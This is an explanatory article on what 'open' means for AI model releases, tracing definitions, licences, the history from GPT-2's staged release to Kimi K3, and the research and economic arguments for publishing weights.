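# Openness as a default in the release of AI models, and its relation to other governance values

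## What does it mean to release an AI model openly?

An AI model is a computer program that has learned from data how to turn an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Releasing a model openly means publishing it so that other people can run it on their own machines. Nearly every open release includes the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, which anyone with enough computing power can use to run it. A model whose weights anyone can download is called an open-weight model. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights and offers access only through its own service or a partner's.

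Many researchers, companies and governments treat publishing a model's weights as the default, to be departed from only for sufficient reason. Others favor a different default or none. The dispute involves safety, accountability, competition and control over data, but it is also partly about the word "open". People can agree on the facts of a release and still disagree about whether it was open, because the word may refer to the weights alone, to everything that went into making them, or to the legal terms attached.

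### The parts of a model

Training begins with an architecture, which specifies how the model's calculations fit together. Training code feeds data through those calculations and adjusts the weights, the numbers used in them, in small steps until the outputs improve. The finished weights are stored in a very large file. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI published in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights and takes up 1.56 terabytes (Willison 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*). Separate software, called inference code, applies the weights to whatever a user types in.

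A model's weights, architecture and inference code are together enough to run it. Someone who has them can use the model with no connection to the developer. They can also fine-tune it, which means training it further on new examples to change what it does. Fine-tuning can weaken the model's safeguards, which are meant to stop it from helping with harmful tasks.

To learn how a model came to be as it is, an outsider needs the training code, which shows the procedure and its settings, and the training data, which a researcher can search for biased, private or copyrighted material. When the data stays secret, documentation supplies some of the missing information. A model card describes intended uses, limits and test results, and a data card summarises a dataset. A few developers also publish copies of the weights from partway through training, so that others can follow how the model changed.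 Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, grouped all these parts by their use in accessing the model, analysing its risks and replicating it. The groups overlap, since replication requires the training data, which a risk analyst would also want.

Openness also depends on the licence. Copyright law reserves most rights to the creator, so being able to download a file does not automatically give people the right to use it. *The Model Openness Framework* (White, Haddad and colleagues, 2024) cites a count in which about 65% of the models on Hugging Face, the main platform for sharing them, had no licence. It also argues that ordinary open source licences fit weights poorly, because those licences cover code and weights are data. In May 2026, the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that supports open source projects, released OpenMDW-1.1, a licence for AI models that covers architecture,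 data and weights together (Linux Foundation, 2026). According to Open Source For You, the foundation submitted it in August for approval as an open source licence.

Someone who has a model's parts and permission to use them may still be unable to run it. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes release, the decision to make a component available, from access, which depends on the user's resources, the component's technical usability and whether it serves the user's purpose. No personal computer can hold Kimi K3 in working memory, for example, so most people who want the model have to go through a company that hosts it. Willison counted seven such companies on the day of release.

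### Definitions that disagree

The Open Source Initiative, the nonprofit that maintains the standard definition of open source software, published version 1.0 of its Open Source AI Definition in October 2024. It provides a yes-or-no test. An AI system is open source if its terms let people use it for any purpose without asking permission, study how it works, modify it, and share it with or without changes. People can exercise those freedoms only if they have the "preferred form" for making modifications, and for a machine-learning system this has three elements:

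- the parameters, such as the weights;
- the complete source code for training and running the system;
- "data information", a description of the training data detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system.

The developer must describe all the data, including any it cannot share, and list where others can find or buy the rest, but it does not have to provide the data itself.

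Critics and defenders of that last concession disagree about whether training data is to a model what source code is to a program. The Open Source Initiative's *Clarifying Misunderstandings About the Open Source AI Definition* argues that it is not. Humans write the source code of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, and anyone can reliably rebuild the working program from it. But nobody writes a language model's behaviour line by line, and even its creators struggle to reproduce the result of a training run. However, the post also lists "all legally shareable data" among the things needed for modification, while the definition itself requires only a description of the data and a list of sources.

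OSPO Alliance (2025), a network of open source programme offices, collected objections to the definition from both sides. The Free Software Foundation, which campaigns for users' rights over software, would call an application nonfree as a whole if its developer withheld the training data, even for a good reason such as medical privacy, though it might excuse people for using it. Bradley Kuhn of the Software Freedom Conservancy was not sure whether respect for users requires public training data, and expected a reasonable answer to take at least a decade. Others object that the definition asks too much. Developers have made thousands of modified versions of Llama, Meta's family of open-weight models, without the training code or the data-processing code, and none of the top commercial releases meets the definition.

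The Llama example raises a substantive objection to strict definitions of openness. If the preferred form for modification is whatever people actually work from, then the weights and a little code are nearly enough, and requiring the rest needs another justification. The freedom to study is one. Fine-tuning changes a model's behaviour without explaining it, and a researcher who wants to know why a model treats one group of people worse than another will eventually have to examine its training data.

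White and colleagues take a different route and grade models. They separate two things that the word "open" runs together. Completeness is how many of the parts a developer releases; openness, in their usage, is whether the licences on those parts allow anyone to use, inspect, modify and pass them on without restriction. The resulting standard, LF AI & Data's *The Model Openness Framework (MOF) Specification* (2024), comes from a branch of the Linux Foundation and sorts 17 components into three cumulative classes:

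| Class | What the developer adds | What an outsider can then do |
|---|---|---|
| III, Open Model | Architecture, final weights, technical report, evaluation results, model card, data card | Build products, fine-tune |
| II, Open Tooling Model | Code for training, inference and evaluation; evaluation data; supporting tools | Understand the training process, check benchmark claims |
| I, Open Science Model | Training datasets, data-processing code, research paper, intermediate weights | Audit from end to end, reproduce a similar model |

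On this scale, the Open Source Initiative's definition falls between Class II and Class I. It requires developers to publish their data-processing code, which only Class I includes, but lets them withhold the datasets, which Class I requires.

Solaiman's gradient, the oldest of these schemes, has six levels. The first is a fully closed system, which only the developer can use. The next four are gradual or staged release; hosted access through a website or app; access through a cloud service or an API, an interface that lets other programs send requests to the model; and downloadable weights. The last is full openness, with every component public. More open releases are easier for outsiders to audit, but their misuse is harder to control. Staged release fits the scheme poorly because it describes the timing of a release, while the other levels describe how much access people have. Solaiman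 remarks that GPT-2, which OpenAI released in stages in 2019, might now count as downloadable.

The graded schemes can conflict as well. BLOOM is a multilingual language model that more than 1,000 researchers in the BigScience project developed in public. Solaiman puts it at the fully open end because the project released its components, but White and colleagues call it only "source-available" because its licence restricts use. Both descriptions are accurate, but a single scale from closed to open cannot show both that a model's components have been released and that its licence restricts their use.

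Laws and purchasing rules need a yes-or-no definition of openness rather than a graded one. Such a definition also provides a basis for accusations of openwashing, which means calling a model open while withholding components or rights that the word implies. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse, two researchers at Radboud University, surveyed 40 text generators that their makers described as "open" or "open source" and found that roughly the bottom third offered the weights and little or no detail about anything else. Developers have reason to stretch the label because it brings a better reputation and sometimes lighter regulation, as under the EU's AI Act.

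Opinion has nonetheless moved toward treating openness as a matter of degree. OpenUK's *AI Openness Report July 2026* describes the meaning of open source in AI as unresolved, finds that the Open Source Initiative's definition "did not gain support", and favours measuring openness component by component. In *Unpacking Open Source Artificial Intelligence*, François et al. (2026) offer a descriptive framework of this kind and deliberately set no list of requirements. According to Columbia IGP's *Openness as Antidote*, the collaborators included people from the Open Source Initiative. Paris and Moon (2025) would also consider what people can do with a system and the ethical aims that openness is supposed to serve. The shift means that calling an AI model "open source" tells a reader little until someone specifies which parts are released and on what terms. It does not show that the strict definition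 was mistaken, since a standard that few products meet may still be right.

### Judging each component separately

In *Untangling AI Openness* (*Wisconsin Law Review*, 2026; earlier draft titled *Unbundling AI Openness*), Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma go furthest in treating openness as a matter of degree. They divide an AI system into eight components: data; source code; weights; compute, meaning chips and the electricity to run them; system prompts, the standing instructions that a provider places ahead of the user's text; operational controls and records, such as content filters and usage logs; the application that people see; and the human labour behind all of it.

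Their reasoning starts from the history of software. The most important component of an open source program was its source code. Developers opened it technically by posting it in a public repository and legally by attaching a licence, and policymakers came to equate openness with access to source code. AI systems have no single component that matters as much, and different firms control the pieces. One designs the chips, another owns an archive of text, and a third holds the weights. Opening a given piece may help one public aim and harm another. They therefore conclude that openness is valuable only for its effects, and that the sensible questions are what is open, how open it is, and to what end. They also worry that when people picture openness as all or nothing, a ban on open models starts to look like an ordinary policy option, which it never was for open source software in general.

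A developer may release some components of a model and withhold others. Anthropic publishes Claude's system prompts but not its weights. The French company Mistral published the weights of its Mistral 7B model but declined to share details of its training data, citing competition.

The unbundling has limits. Nobel and colleagues stress that components constrain one another, so open weights that run only on a handful of proprietary computing clusters are less open in practice than their licence suggests. The components are also unequal, because publishing the weights immediately lets anyone with suitable hardware run the model, while publishing a data card or a system prompt does not. Nobel and colleagues fault a 2024 report by a US agency, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, for concentrating almost entirely on the risks of releasing weights. That focus made the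 report a narrow account of openness, but it is easier to defend as a guide to where the risk lies.

### Four releases compared

The table below compares four releases. The entries for GPT-J, a language model from the decentralised research collective EleutherAI, are based on Solaiman and on White and colleagues. The entries for Meta's Llama 4 and Anthropic's Claude 4, both from 2025, are based on a survey that Nobel and colleagues attach to their article. The entries for Kimi K3 are based on Willison's account and Moonshot AI's download page.

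| Release | Weights | Inference code | Training code | Training data | Terms on the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | Public | Public | Public | Public (a dataset called the Pile) | Apache 2.0, a standard open source licence |
| Llama 4 | Public | Public | Private | Private | Meta's own licence, with restrictions |
| Kimi K3 | Public | Public | None reported | None reported | Moonshot's own licence, with restrictions |
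| Claude 4 | Private | Private | Private | Private | None; customers use the model as a service |

Meta's licence for Llama 3.1, from July 2024, requires any company with more than 700 million monthly users to obtain a separate licence, and an accompanying policy lists prohibited uses. Moonshot's terms have tightened. Its 2025 licence for Kimi K2 added one condition to a standard open source licence, that any product with more than 100 million monthly users or more than $20 million in monthly revenue display the model's name. The K3 licence applies its restriction to firms that sell access to models as a service. Such a firm must sign an agreement with Moonshot before any commercial use if it and its affiliates have had revenue above $20 million over any twelve months. The blog Interconnected called this threshold "comically low" because almost every cloud platform that resells models exceeds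 it. Willison credits Moonshot with consistently describing K3 as "open weight" and never as open source, so the charge of openwashing does not apply.

Only GPT-J has a plausible claim to be open source in the strict sense. Llama and Kimi K3 do not qualify because their licences require some users to ask permission. They do not meet even Class III of the Model Openness Framework, which requires an open licence on the weights. Claude 4 does not meet it either, so the framework leaves all three unclassified, even though anyone can download Llama and Kimi K3 and nobody can download Claude 4. Solaiman's gradient separates them, with Llama and Kimi K3 as downloadable and Claude 4 as cloud access.

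A developer can release a model under a permissive licence and still withhold parts of it. DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, published the weights of its R1 model under the MIT licence, which requires little more than attribution, and expressly allowed distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of another. It kept its training data and training code private, as Meta did. Six of the ten models in the survey by Nobel and colleagues had public weights, but only one of the six, Nvidia's Nemotron 4, also came with its training code and part of its data. No developer published running logs of how any of the ten models performs in use. Arguments about "open" frontier models, those at or near the highest capability of their time, are nearly always about published weights.

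### Published weights cannot be recalled

A developer can publish the weights of a closed model at any time, as Moonshot did on 27 July 2026 with Kimi K3, which it had offered only through its own platform since 16 July. Once the weights are published, the developer cannot withdraw them, because it has no way to find and delete the copies other people have made. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), written jointly by the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, calls open-weight release "one-directional" and treats this as one of its defining features. The point has some force because Z.AI releases open models itself.

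A company that hosts its own model can correct a fault for every user at once, block an abusive customer, or switch the model off. After an open release, the developer can publish a corrected version, but the old copies keep working, and the correction reaches only those who install it. The developer also cannot see who is using the model or for what.

A model's weights can become public through accident or theft as well as by the developer's decision, so a closed model stays closed only while its developer keeps the weights secure. In 2022 Stability AI planned to release its image generator Stable Diffusion in stages, with hosted access before the weights, but the weights leaked 12 days after the hosted release.

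No one can undo the spread of a particular set of weights, but the developer can still keep its next model closed or, as Moonshot did after K2, attach stricter terms to it. Very large models also depend on hosting companies, which a court or regulator can reach more easily than a private individual with a copy. A hospital or laboratory that relies on a downloaded model is protected if the supplier withdraws it, unlike a customer of a closed service. Supporters and opponents of open release both appeal to this permanence but disagree about whom it protects.

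### Four meanings of "open by default"

The phrase "open by default" can express any of four claims, and evidence for one may do nothing for the others.

Openness can refer to a research norm that scientists owe one another the materials needed to check and extend a result. White and colleagues take this norm from open science and build their framework on it. The norm requires far more than releasing weights, so a laboratory that publishes a model but withholds the data has not met it, however many people download the model.

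Openness can also describe a company's policy. Nobel and colleagues interpret Meta's release of Llama as a calculated move that drew outside developers to build on Meta's technology and undercut rivals that charge for access. A policy adopted for commercial reasons can change when those reasons no longer hold. In July 2025 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wrote that the company would need to be "careful about what we choose to open source".

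As a legal presumption, the phrase means that the state should leave developers free to publish unless it can justify a restriction. Dozens of technology companies took a similar position in an open letter of 24 July 2026, urging the US government to prefer targeted legal and commercial frameworks to sweeping restrictions. One can accept the presumption and still think that a particular developer would be foolish to publish a particular model, just as one can defend a newspaper's right to print a story and still think the newspaper should have dropped it.

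Finally, some people hold that openness is good in itself. White and colleagues describe a wider open knowledge movement, whose members believe all knowledge should be free to share. Nobel and colleagues deny that openness is valuable for its own sake. The disagreement matters in practice only when the usual benefits are missing. Suppose releasing a model would help some criminals and no researchers. Someone who values openness for its results would have no reason to release the model, while someone who values it for its own sake would still count withholding the weights as a loss and would have to justify it by arguing that preventing the crimes matters more.

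## How did open release become the expected practice?

The expectation that developers publish their models grew out of two older practices. In the free software movement, which Richard Stallman began with the GNU project in 1983, programmers published source code so that users could change the programs they ran. Scientists published their methods so that others could check their results. Researchers developed machine learning in both universities and companies, and they adopted some practices from each.

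In the 2010s it became common to post a model along with the paper describing it. *One of Silicon Valley's Most Divisive Topics* (Paris, Guo and Moon, 2025) gives two examples from large companies: ResNet, an image-recognition model from Microsoft, and BERT, a language model from Google. Researchers could adapt BERT to a new task without paying to train it from scratch, and the digital rights group EFF credited it with massive waves of follow-up research in under six months. Companies also gave away frameworks, the software used to build and train models. Google released TensorFlow in 2015, and Facebook followed with PyTorch.

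Companies had their own reasons to release their work openly. EFF thought that an open research culture rewarded private laboratories for publishing work they would otherwise have kept to themselves. Paris and colleagues list commercial benefits, including reputation, influence over industry standards and recruits who already know the company's tools.

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), the philosopher Nick Bostrom found leading developers highly open and expected the short- and medium-term effects to be good on balance, according to the policy institute Chatham House. He was less certain about the long run. If rivals can copy every advance, no developer gets far enough ahead to slow down for safety work, but openness also makes it harder for one group to monopolise a very powerful system. Bostrom was writing about source code, scientific results and platforms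 in general, not about any particular model.

### OpenAI withholds GPT-2

OpenAI, founded as a nonprofit in 2015, broke with the practice on 14 February 2019, when it announced GPT-2 in *Better language models and their implications* (2019). GPT-2 was a language model with 1.5 billion weights, trained to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages. It could continue a prompt for several fairly coherent paragraphs. OpenAI released a technical paper and a version of the model about 8% of the full size, but withheld the dataset, the training code and the full model's weights.

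OpenAI said it withheld the weights for safety reasons, fearing that people would use the model to write misleading news, impersonate others and mass-produce abuse, spam and phishing messages. The company called the decision an experiment and admitted it was unsure it was right. It knew that some researchers could reproduce the model, but expected that withholding the weights would limit how many groups could do so at first and give the field time to discuss what it ought to publish.

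Many machine-learning researchers did not believe this. According to a review of the year from CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, they suspected OpenAI of seeking media attention and complained that they could not replicate or verify the work. People in AI policy mostly approved, even those who thought GPT-2 itself not especially risky. One defence, The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model*, argued that AI research could not progress sustainably unless developers considered how people might misuse what they released.

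EFF objected mainly to how OpenAI had withheld the full model. Journalists had tried it while academics could not, and OpenAI had published a list of dangers without a rigorous assessment to support it. EFF also rejected the company's phrase "responsible disclosure". In computer security, the phrase means that someone who finds a flaw tells the vendor, waits for a repair and then publishes. Nobody could repair the public's vulnerability to fake text in that way, and OpenAI had set no date for publishing. EFF feared that other private laboratories would feel free to withhold their work.

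Jeremy Howard, a founder of the research and teaching group fast.ai, considered what the delay would achieve in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019). He estimated that anyone could train a copy in a month by renting 80 graphics processors for about $50,000, or perhaps twice that after trial and error. Withholding the model therefore gave society at least a couple of months' warning, which he thought worth having. But a foreign government planning a disinformation campaign could easily pay $100,000, while a small group trying to build defences could not, and Howard ended undecided about whether withholding the model was right.

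### Four steps in nine months

In May 2019, after first withholding the full GPT-2 model, OpenAI adopted a policy it called staged release. It would publish increasingly large versions and study the effects of each before publishing the next, while selected partners examined the largest versions in private. OpenAI released a model with 355 million weights that month, one with 774 million in August and the full model in November. Before the May release, it considered how easily each size produced coherent text, how soon others would replicate the model and how people had used it so far.

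The partners measured some of the risks that had originally been feared. Researchers at Cornell University found that 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2 articles credible, compared with 83% for real articles from *The New York Times*, though a person had selected the GPT-2 samples. OpenAI said in August that such results made it more cautious. By November, respondents to another Cornell survey had rated the full model's text 6.91 out of 10 for credibility and the 774-million-parameter version's 6.72. OpenAI took the small difference as a reason to release the full model. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute had meanwhile fine-tuned GPT-2 to write propaganda for four extremist positions. OpenAI's own detector caught about 95% of the full model's output, but the company considered it too unreliable to use alone.

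OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far" and acknowledged that it could not see every threat. The delay may have given people time to prepare, or GPT-2 may never have been useful enough to abuse. The evidence fits both explanations, and there was no comparison case in which OpenAI published everything in February.

Replication went about as fast as Howard had expected. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had reproduced the model. Connor Leahy, an independent researcher, announced a plan to publish a copy in defiance of OpenAI, but dropped it after talking to the company and others. Vanya Cohen, a recent graduate of Brown University, recreated an open version. He told MIT Technology Review that withholding GPT-2 slowed research on countermeasures more than it slowed copying (*OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI*, 2019).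 By November other organisations had published larger language models, but OpenAI said it kept to its schedule so that the field would have one complete test case.

Even so, Hugging Face, the University of Washington with the Allen Institute for AI, and the startup AI21 Labs followed the example in 2019 and held back larger versions of their own text generators. Chip Huyen, then an engineer at Nvidia, thought staged release was of little use for a model so easy to copy, but expected it to matter as a precedent.

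Later judgements were mixed. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) describes the small first release as an attempt to gain time to test for bias and prepare for misuse. It proposes that a neutral board decide who gets early access, since auditors chosen by the developer may fear losing access if they publish unflattering results. Solaiman, who had led OpenAI's report on the release, later wrote that substantial research on social effects generally takes weeks, months or sometimes years, so a short gap between stages may accomplish little.

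Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director in 2019 and later a co-founder of Anthropic, became more critical. In *Import AI 375*, Clark (2024) wrote that the team had made "some very confident claims" about safety and policy. In a passage quoted in *GPT-2 five years later* (Willison, 2024), he still expects well-founded forecasts of harm to come true eventually, but admits that forecasters have a poor record of predicting when the harms will arrive and how severe they will be. Willison noted that training a GPT-2-class model cost around $20 by then.

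### Theories of when to publish

The GPT-2 dispute produced a small academic literature. In *The Tension Between Openness and Prudence in AI Research*, Jess Whittlestone and Aviv Ovadya traced the disagreement to differences in beliefs and values. Two researchers may both want to prevent harm but disagree about how soon misuse will come or whether restrictions would reduce it. Others agree about the risk but weigh the harm of secrecy to science differently. Whittlestone and Ovadya wanted the field to develop publication norms that took both concerns seriously, and pointed out that researchers have options between publishing everything and publishing nothing.

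*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020), by Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe, examines when publishing research helps attackers more than defenders. Publication helps attackers little if they already have the knowledge, could soon discover it themselves or lack the skill to apply it. It helps defenders a lot if it leads to a remedy that works and spreads quickly. This is often possible with software flaws, because a vendor can write a patch and send it to every user. Many harmful uses of AI exploit people or institutions, which take longer to fix. Shevlane and Dafoe therefore warned AI researchers against assuming that the case for disclosure in computer security applies to AI, where publication might sometimes favour attackers. EFF had also criticised the analogy between the two fields, but did so to argue for publication.

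### GPT-3, LLaMA and Llama 2

When OpenAI introduced GPT-3 in June 2020, it sold access through an API and never published the weights. It said that a hosted service would let it cut off abusive users, that the revenue would pay for research, and that few outsiders could afford to run so large a model. OpenAI later maintained that its controls had reduced harm compared with "a more hands-off approach". Microsoft, its main investor, took an exclusive licence to GPT-3 in September 2020, which gave sceptics an obvious commercial explanation for withholding the weights. Chatham House records that by February 2023 the company was saying "we were wrong in our original thinking about openness". Chatham House also reports that critics suspected companies of closing their models as much to protect their market value as to protect the public.

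Volunteers and public researchers built open alternatives to GPT-3. Leahy, who had kept his copy of GPT-2 private, co-founded EleutherAI in 2020 to produce them, and BigScience published BLOOM, a model comparable in size to GPT-3, in July 2022.

In February 2023, Meta tried a compromise between open and closed release with LLaMA. Approved researchers could get the weights under a noncommercial licence, a restriction Meta said was meant to prevent misuse. About a week later, someone posted a link to the weights on the message board 4chan, and copies spread beyond Meta's control. Within weeks, programmers had LLaMA running on laptops. The leak alarmed some US legislators and showed that vetting applicants is a weak safeguard once many people have the same file. It also showed Meta how much outside developers would do with a capable model, at no cost to the company.

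Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023 and allowed most commercial use. It argued that openness improved safety because more people could test a public model and find its faults. Mark Zuckerberg later added a competitive reason, saying that Meta should not have to build its products on a rival's closed system. Critics accepted this reason more readily than the label "open source", and accused Meta of openwashing, or overstating how open its models were.

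Mistral, founded in Paris in 2023, published its first models but kept Mistral Large closed in early 2024. Chatham House saw this as a repeat of OpenAI's move from open to closed, completed in less than a year.

### DeepSeek R1 and gpt-oss

DeepSeek published R1, a model that works through problems step by step before answering, on 20 January 2025. Press coverage of open AI rose sharply afterwards. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in 2024 that publishing was more a cultural choice than a commercial one and helped attract talent. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, gives more weight to self-interest. The attention R1 received showed Chinese startups that an open release could bring investors and staff. Chip shortages also make it hard for them to serve customers while training the next model, and a company that publishes its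 weights can let others run the model for customers.

OpenAI returned to open weights in August 2025 with gpt-oss, its first open language model since GPT-2. Sam Altman, its chief executive, had conceded after DeepSeek released R1 that OpenAI needed a different open source strategy. The company approved the release partly because gpt-oss was weaker than the best closed models, including GPT-5, which OpenAI launched two days later. Meanwhile, Meta was moving away from open release. It delayed Behemoth, its largest Llama model, and cited "novel safety concerns" as a reason it might withhold future systems.

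The AI Frontiers guest commentary *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) described the two companies as converging on an unspoken rule of publishing models that are behind the frontier and keeping frontier models closed. It treated the safety argument as serious but the evidence for it as thin. Outsiders have trouble judging companies' safety claims, because the models a company might consider too dangerous to publish are usually also the ones it can charge the most for.

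### Who publishes their strongest models now

By December 2026 most leading US developers followed that rule, while several Chinese ones published their best work.

| Developer | Open-weight releases | Models held back |
|---|---|---|
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K3 (July 2026), Kimi K3.1 Pro (November 2026) | K3, for 11 days |
| Alibaba | Many Qwen models | The larger Max models, such as Qwen3-Max (2025) |
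| Mistral | Mistral 7B (2023), Mistral Large 4 (2026) | Mistral Large (2024) |
| Meta | Llama series, Muse Spark Open (October 2026) | Muse Wonder (October 2026) |
| OpenAI | GPT-2 (2019), gpt-oss (2025) | GPT-3 and its successors |
| Google | Gemma series | Gemini series |
| Anthropic | None | All Claude models |

Moonshot has the clearest commercial motive for open release. Three days after it unveiled K3, it stopped taking new subscriptions because demand exceeded its computing capacity. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) explains that publishing the weights could spread K3 far beyond Moonshot's own machines. On 3 December, K3's successor, K3.1 Pro, led all open-weight models and was about three months behind the best closed models, by the measure in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026).

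Alibaba publishes many Qwen models but keeps its Max models closed. The open ones are among the most widely adapted in the world, and Webster suggests that their users may send more business to Chinese cloud providers. Customers who want a Max model have to use Alibaba's service, so the open models also serve as advertising for the paid ones.

Meta now releases some models openly and keeps others closed. *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026) reports that Alexandr Wang, Meta's AI chief, said the company generally does not open its most advanced technology for reasons of security and performance. It also reports that Zuckerberg suggested on a podcast that it could be dangerous for competitors to keep their most powerful models secret. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) justifies the open model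 by citing users' freedom to run AI at home and the progress of safety research, and reports extra safety training before release.

Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, thinks Muse Spark Open is probably a retrained Muse Spark 1.2, although version 1.3 had already come out. A company that deploys the model and earns more than $20 million a month across its whole business must get a separate licence. Lambert compares this requirement with the terms other developers use to claim a share of revenue from firms that resell access.

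Mistral has moved back toward openness. It announced Mistral Large 4 in October 2026, before the weights were available. By 1 December, Amazon (2026) was listing it among open-weight models in a comparison it made while publishing the weights of its own model, Ergo. Amazon said customers wanted to run models on their own hardware and adapt them with their own data. It did not present Ergo's release as a matter of principle.

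Chinese models made up 41% of downloads from Hugging Face in the year to July 2026, the largest share of any country, according to Guangming Online's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026). That report, from the state news agency Xinhua, presents the releases as help for poorer countries. But Webster points out that the Chinese government could stop companies from publishing weights and has not yet decided how to balance openness against security.

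Developers publish less alongside their models than they did when BERT was released. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the training data information required by the Open Source Initiative's definition of open source AI. The scientific practice of publishing enough for others to check a result continues mainly in smaller projects, such as the Allen Institute's OLMo, which released its data and code along with its weights.

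## What is the case for open release by default?

Supporters of open release argue that it makes research possible, lowers prices, helps defenders against cyberattack, spreads power and frees users from dependence on a provider. Each argument supports a default only if people cannot get the benefit through a hosted service, and if the benefit requires developers to publish model weights routinely rather than make a few well-chosen releases.

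AI Frontiers argues that governments should permit powerful open models, including frontier models, and restrict one only when it poses an unacceptable risk that nobody can reduce by less burdensome means.

### Research that needs the weights

The research argument assumes that the public can trust AI models only if outsiders can study them. Some research methods examine a model's internal calculations, and researchers are sure of access to these only if they have the model's weights. If a developer keeps the weights private, only its own staff and outsiders it chooses can do this research.

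Access to a model's weights matters for interpretability research, which tries to explain how the model arrives at its outputs. As a language model processes a sentence, it produces long lists of intermediate numbers called activations. A researcher might record the activations while the model reads true and false statements, look for a pattern that separates the two, and then alter that pattern to see whether the model's answers change. The last step is needed because a pattern can accompany a behaviour without causing it. Researchers can't do this work through an ordinary API, which returns only the model's output. Tse and colleagues make the same point about some research on alignment, the effort to make models act as their developers and users intend.

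Safety researchers also need to train models themselves. Tse and colleagues cite work showing that fine-tuning on common, harmless datasets can unintentionally erode a model's safeguards. Some companies sell fine-tuning as a service, but with conditions. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma point out in *Open-Access AI* (2024) that OpenAI restricts the material its customers may use for fine-tuning and requires them to store it on its servers.

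| Study | What the researcher needs | Could a hosted service supply it? |
|---|---|---|
| Testing answers for bias, errors or unsafe advice | Prompts and outputs | Yes |
| Repeating an experiment years later | The same version of the model | Only while the provider keeps that version running |
| Finding what the internal numbers represent | Activations for each input | Only if the provider exposes them |
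| Testing whether an internal pattern causes a behaviour | The ability to change activations | Only if the provider allows the experiment |
| Testing whether safeguards survive further training | The ability to fine-tune freely | In part, because providers restrict the training material |
| Tracing a behaviour to its source | The training data | Only if the provider shares the data, which weights do not replace |

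A group that has downloaded a model can repeat its experiment for as long as it keeps the file and has the hardware. The best objection is that most of these studies could be done without releasing the weights, because a developer could run an outside researcher's experiment on its own machines and return the results. But the researcher would then depend on the company under study, which could refuse an awkward project or retire the model before anyone checked the findings.

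Researchers can also develop many methods on models well behind the frontier. They need a frontier model mainly to study behaviour that weaker models do not show, or to check whether a method still works on a stronger one. Those are important questions for safety, but few outside groups could run a model as large as Kimi K3 even if they had the weights. The research argument is therefore strong for a steady supply of open models, preferably with their training data, and weaker for publishing every new frontier model.

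### Cheaper models, and who uses them

One argument for publishing weights by default is that it would make AI cheaper for everyone. The developer of a closed model decides who may sell it and for how much. If a model's weights are public and its licence allows it, any company with enough computing power can offer the model, and competition pushes the price towards the cost of the computing. Lower prices bring AI to people who could not otherwise afford it.

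Nagle and Yue (2025), in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, tested much of this chain with data from OpenRouter, a service that passes software developers' requests to dozens of companies running models. They collected daily usage and prices from May to September 2025 and matched each model with its scores on standard tests. Usage is measured in tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes. The average price, weighted by use, was $0.23 per million tokens for open models and $1.86 for closed ones.

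Competition explains much of the difference. Sixteen companies offered DeepSeek-V3, while only OpenAI and its partner Microsoft offered GPT-5. OpenRouter listed five sources for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, but all five charged the same price, which suggests that Anthropic set it.

The open models scored about 90% as high as closed ones on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. The time the best open model took to match the score of the best closed one fell from an average of 27 weeks in the first half of 2024 to 13 weeks a year later.

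Even so, closed models processed about 80% of the tokens and earned about 96% of the revenue. Nagle and Yue simulated moving all of each closed model's usage to an open model that was cheaper and scored better on a test, where one existed. Alibaba's Qwen 235B, for example, beat OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on tests of science and coding at about a tenth of the price. In the simulation, switching cut total spending by about 70%. OpenRouter handles roughly 1% of the market at most, so Nagle and Yue scaled the result up and estimated that buyers worldwide could have saved $24.8 billion in 2025.

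That number measures savings that buyers missed. Nagle and Yue estimate that open models did save their users between $350 million and $1.23 billion, at most about a twentieth of the missed savings, based on what those users would have paid for the cheapest closed model of at least equal quality. This probably understates the benefit, because the calculation holds the prices of closed models fixed, and Nagle and Yue think that cheap open alternatives keep those prices down.

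The $24.8 billion estimate is less certain. It depends on the assumptions that usage on OpenRouter resembles usage elsewhere and that price and test scores capture what buyers want. A company may also care about reliability, legal recourse when something goes wrong, or the cost of rebuilding a product designed around one model. Nagle and Yue acknowledge these possibilities and add that some buyers could have saved money by moving to a newer closed model. They also suggest that some buyers wrongly believe an open model will expose their data.

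OpenRouter's customers have since shifted toward open models. Tunguz (2026), in *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models*, reported in June 2026 that open-weight models had processed 69.1% of tokens in the latest week, among models that could be classed as open or closed. This suggests that the reluctance Nagle and Yue found was partly temporary, but it does not show the state of the whole market. The figure covers one week on a service whose users can switch models easily, and use surges when a new model comes out. Open models' share of revenue may also be much smaller than their share of tokens.

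Neither study of OpenRouter covers people who run models on their own machines. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) comes closer by analysing 2.2 billion downloads of 851,000 models from Hugging Face between June 2020 and August 2025, counting each user at most once a day. The mean size of a downloaded model grew from 827 million parameters in 2023 to about 20 billion in 2025, but the median rose only from 326 million to 406 million, so most downloads were of models small enough for a laptop.

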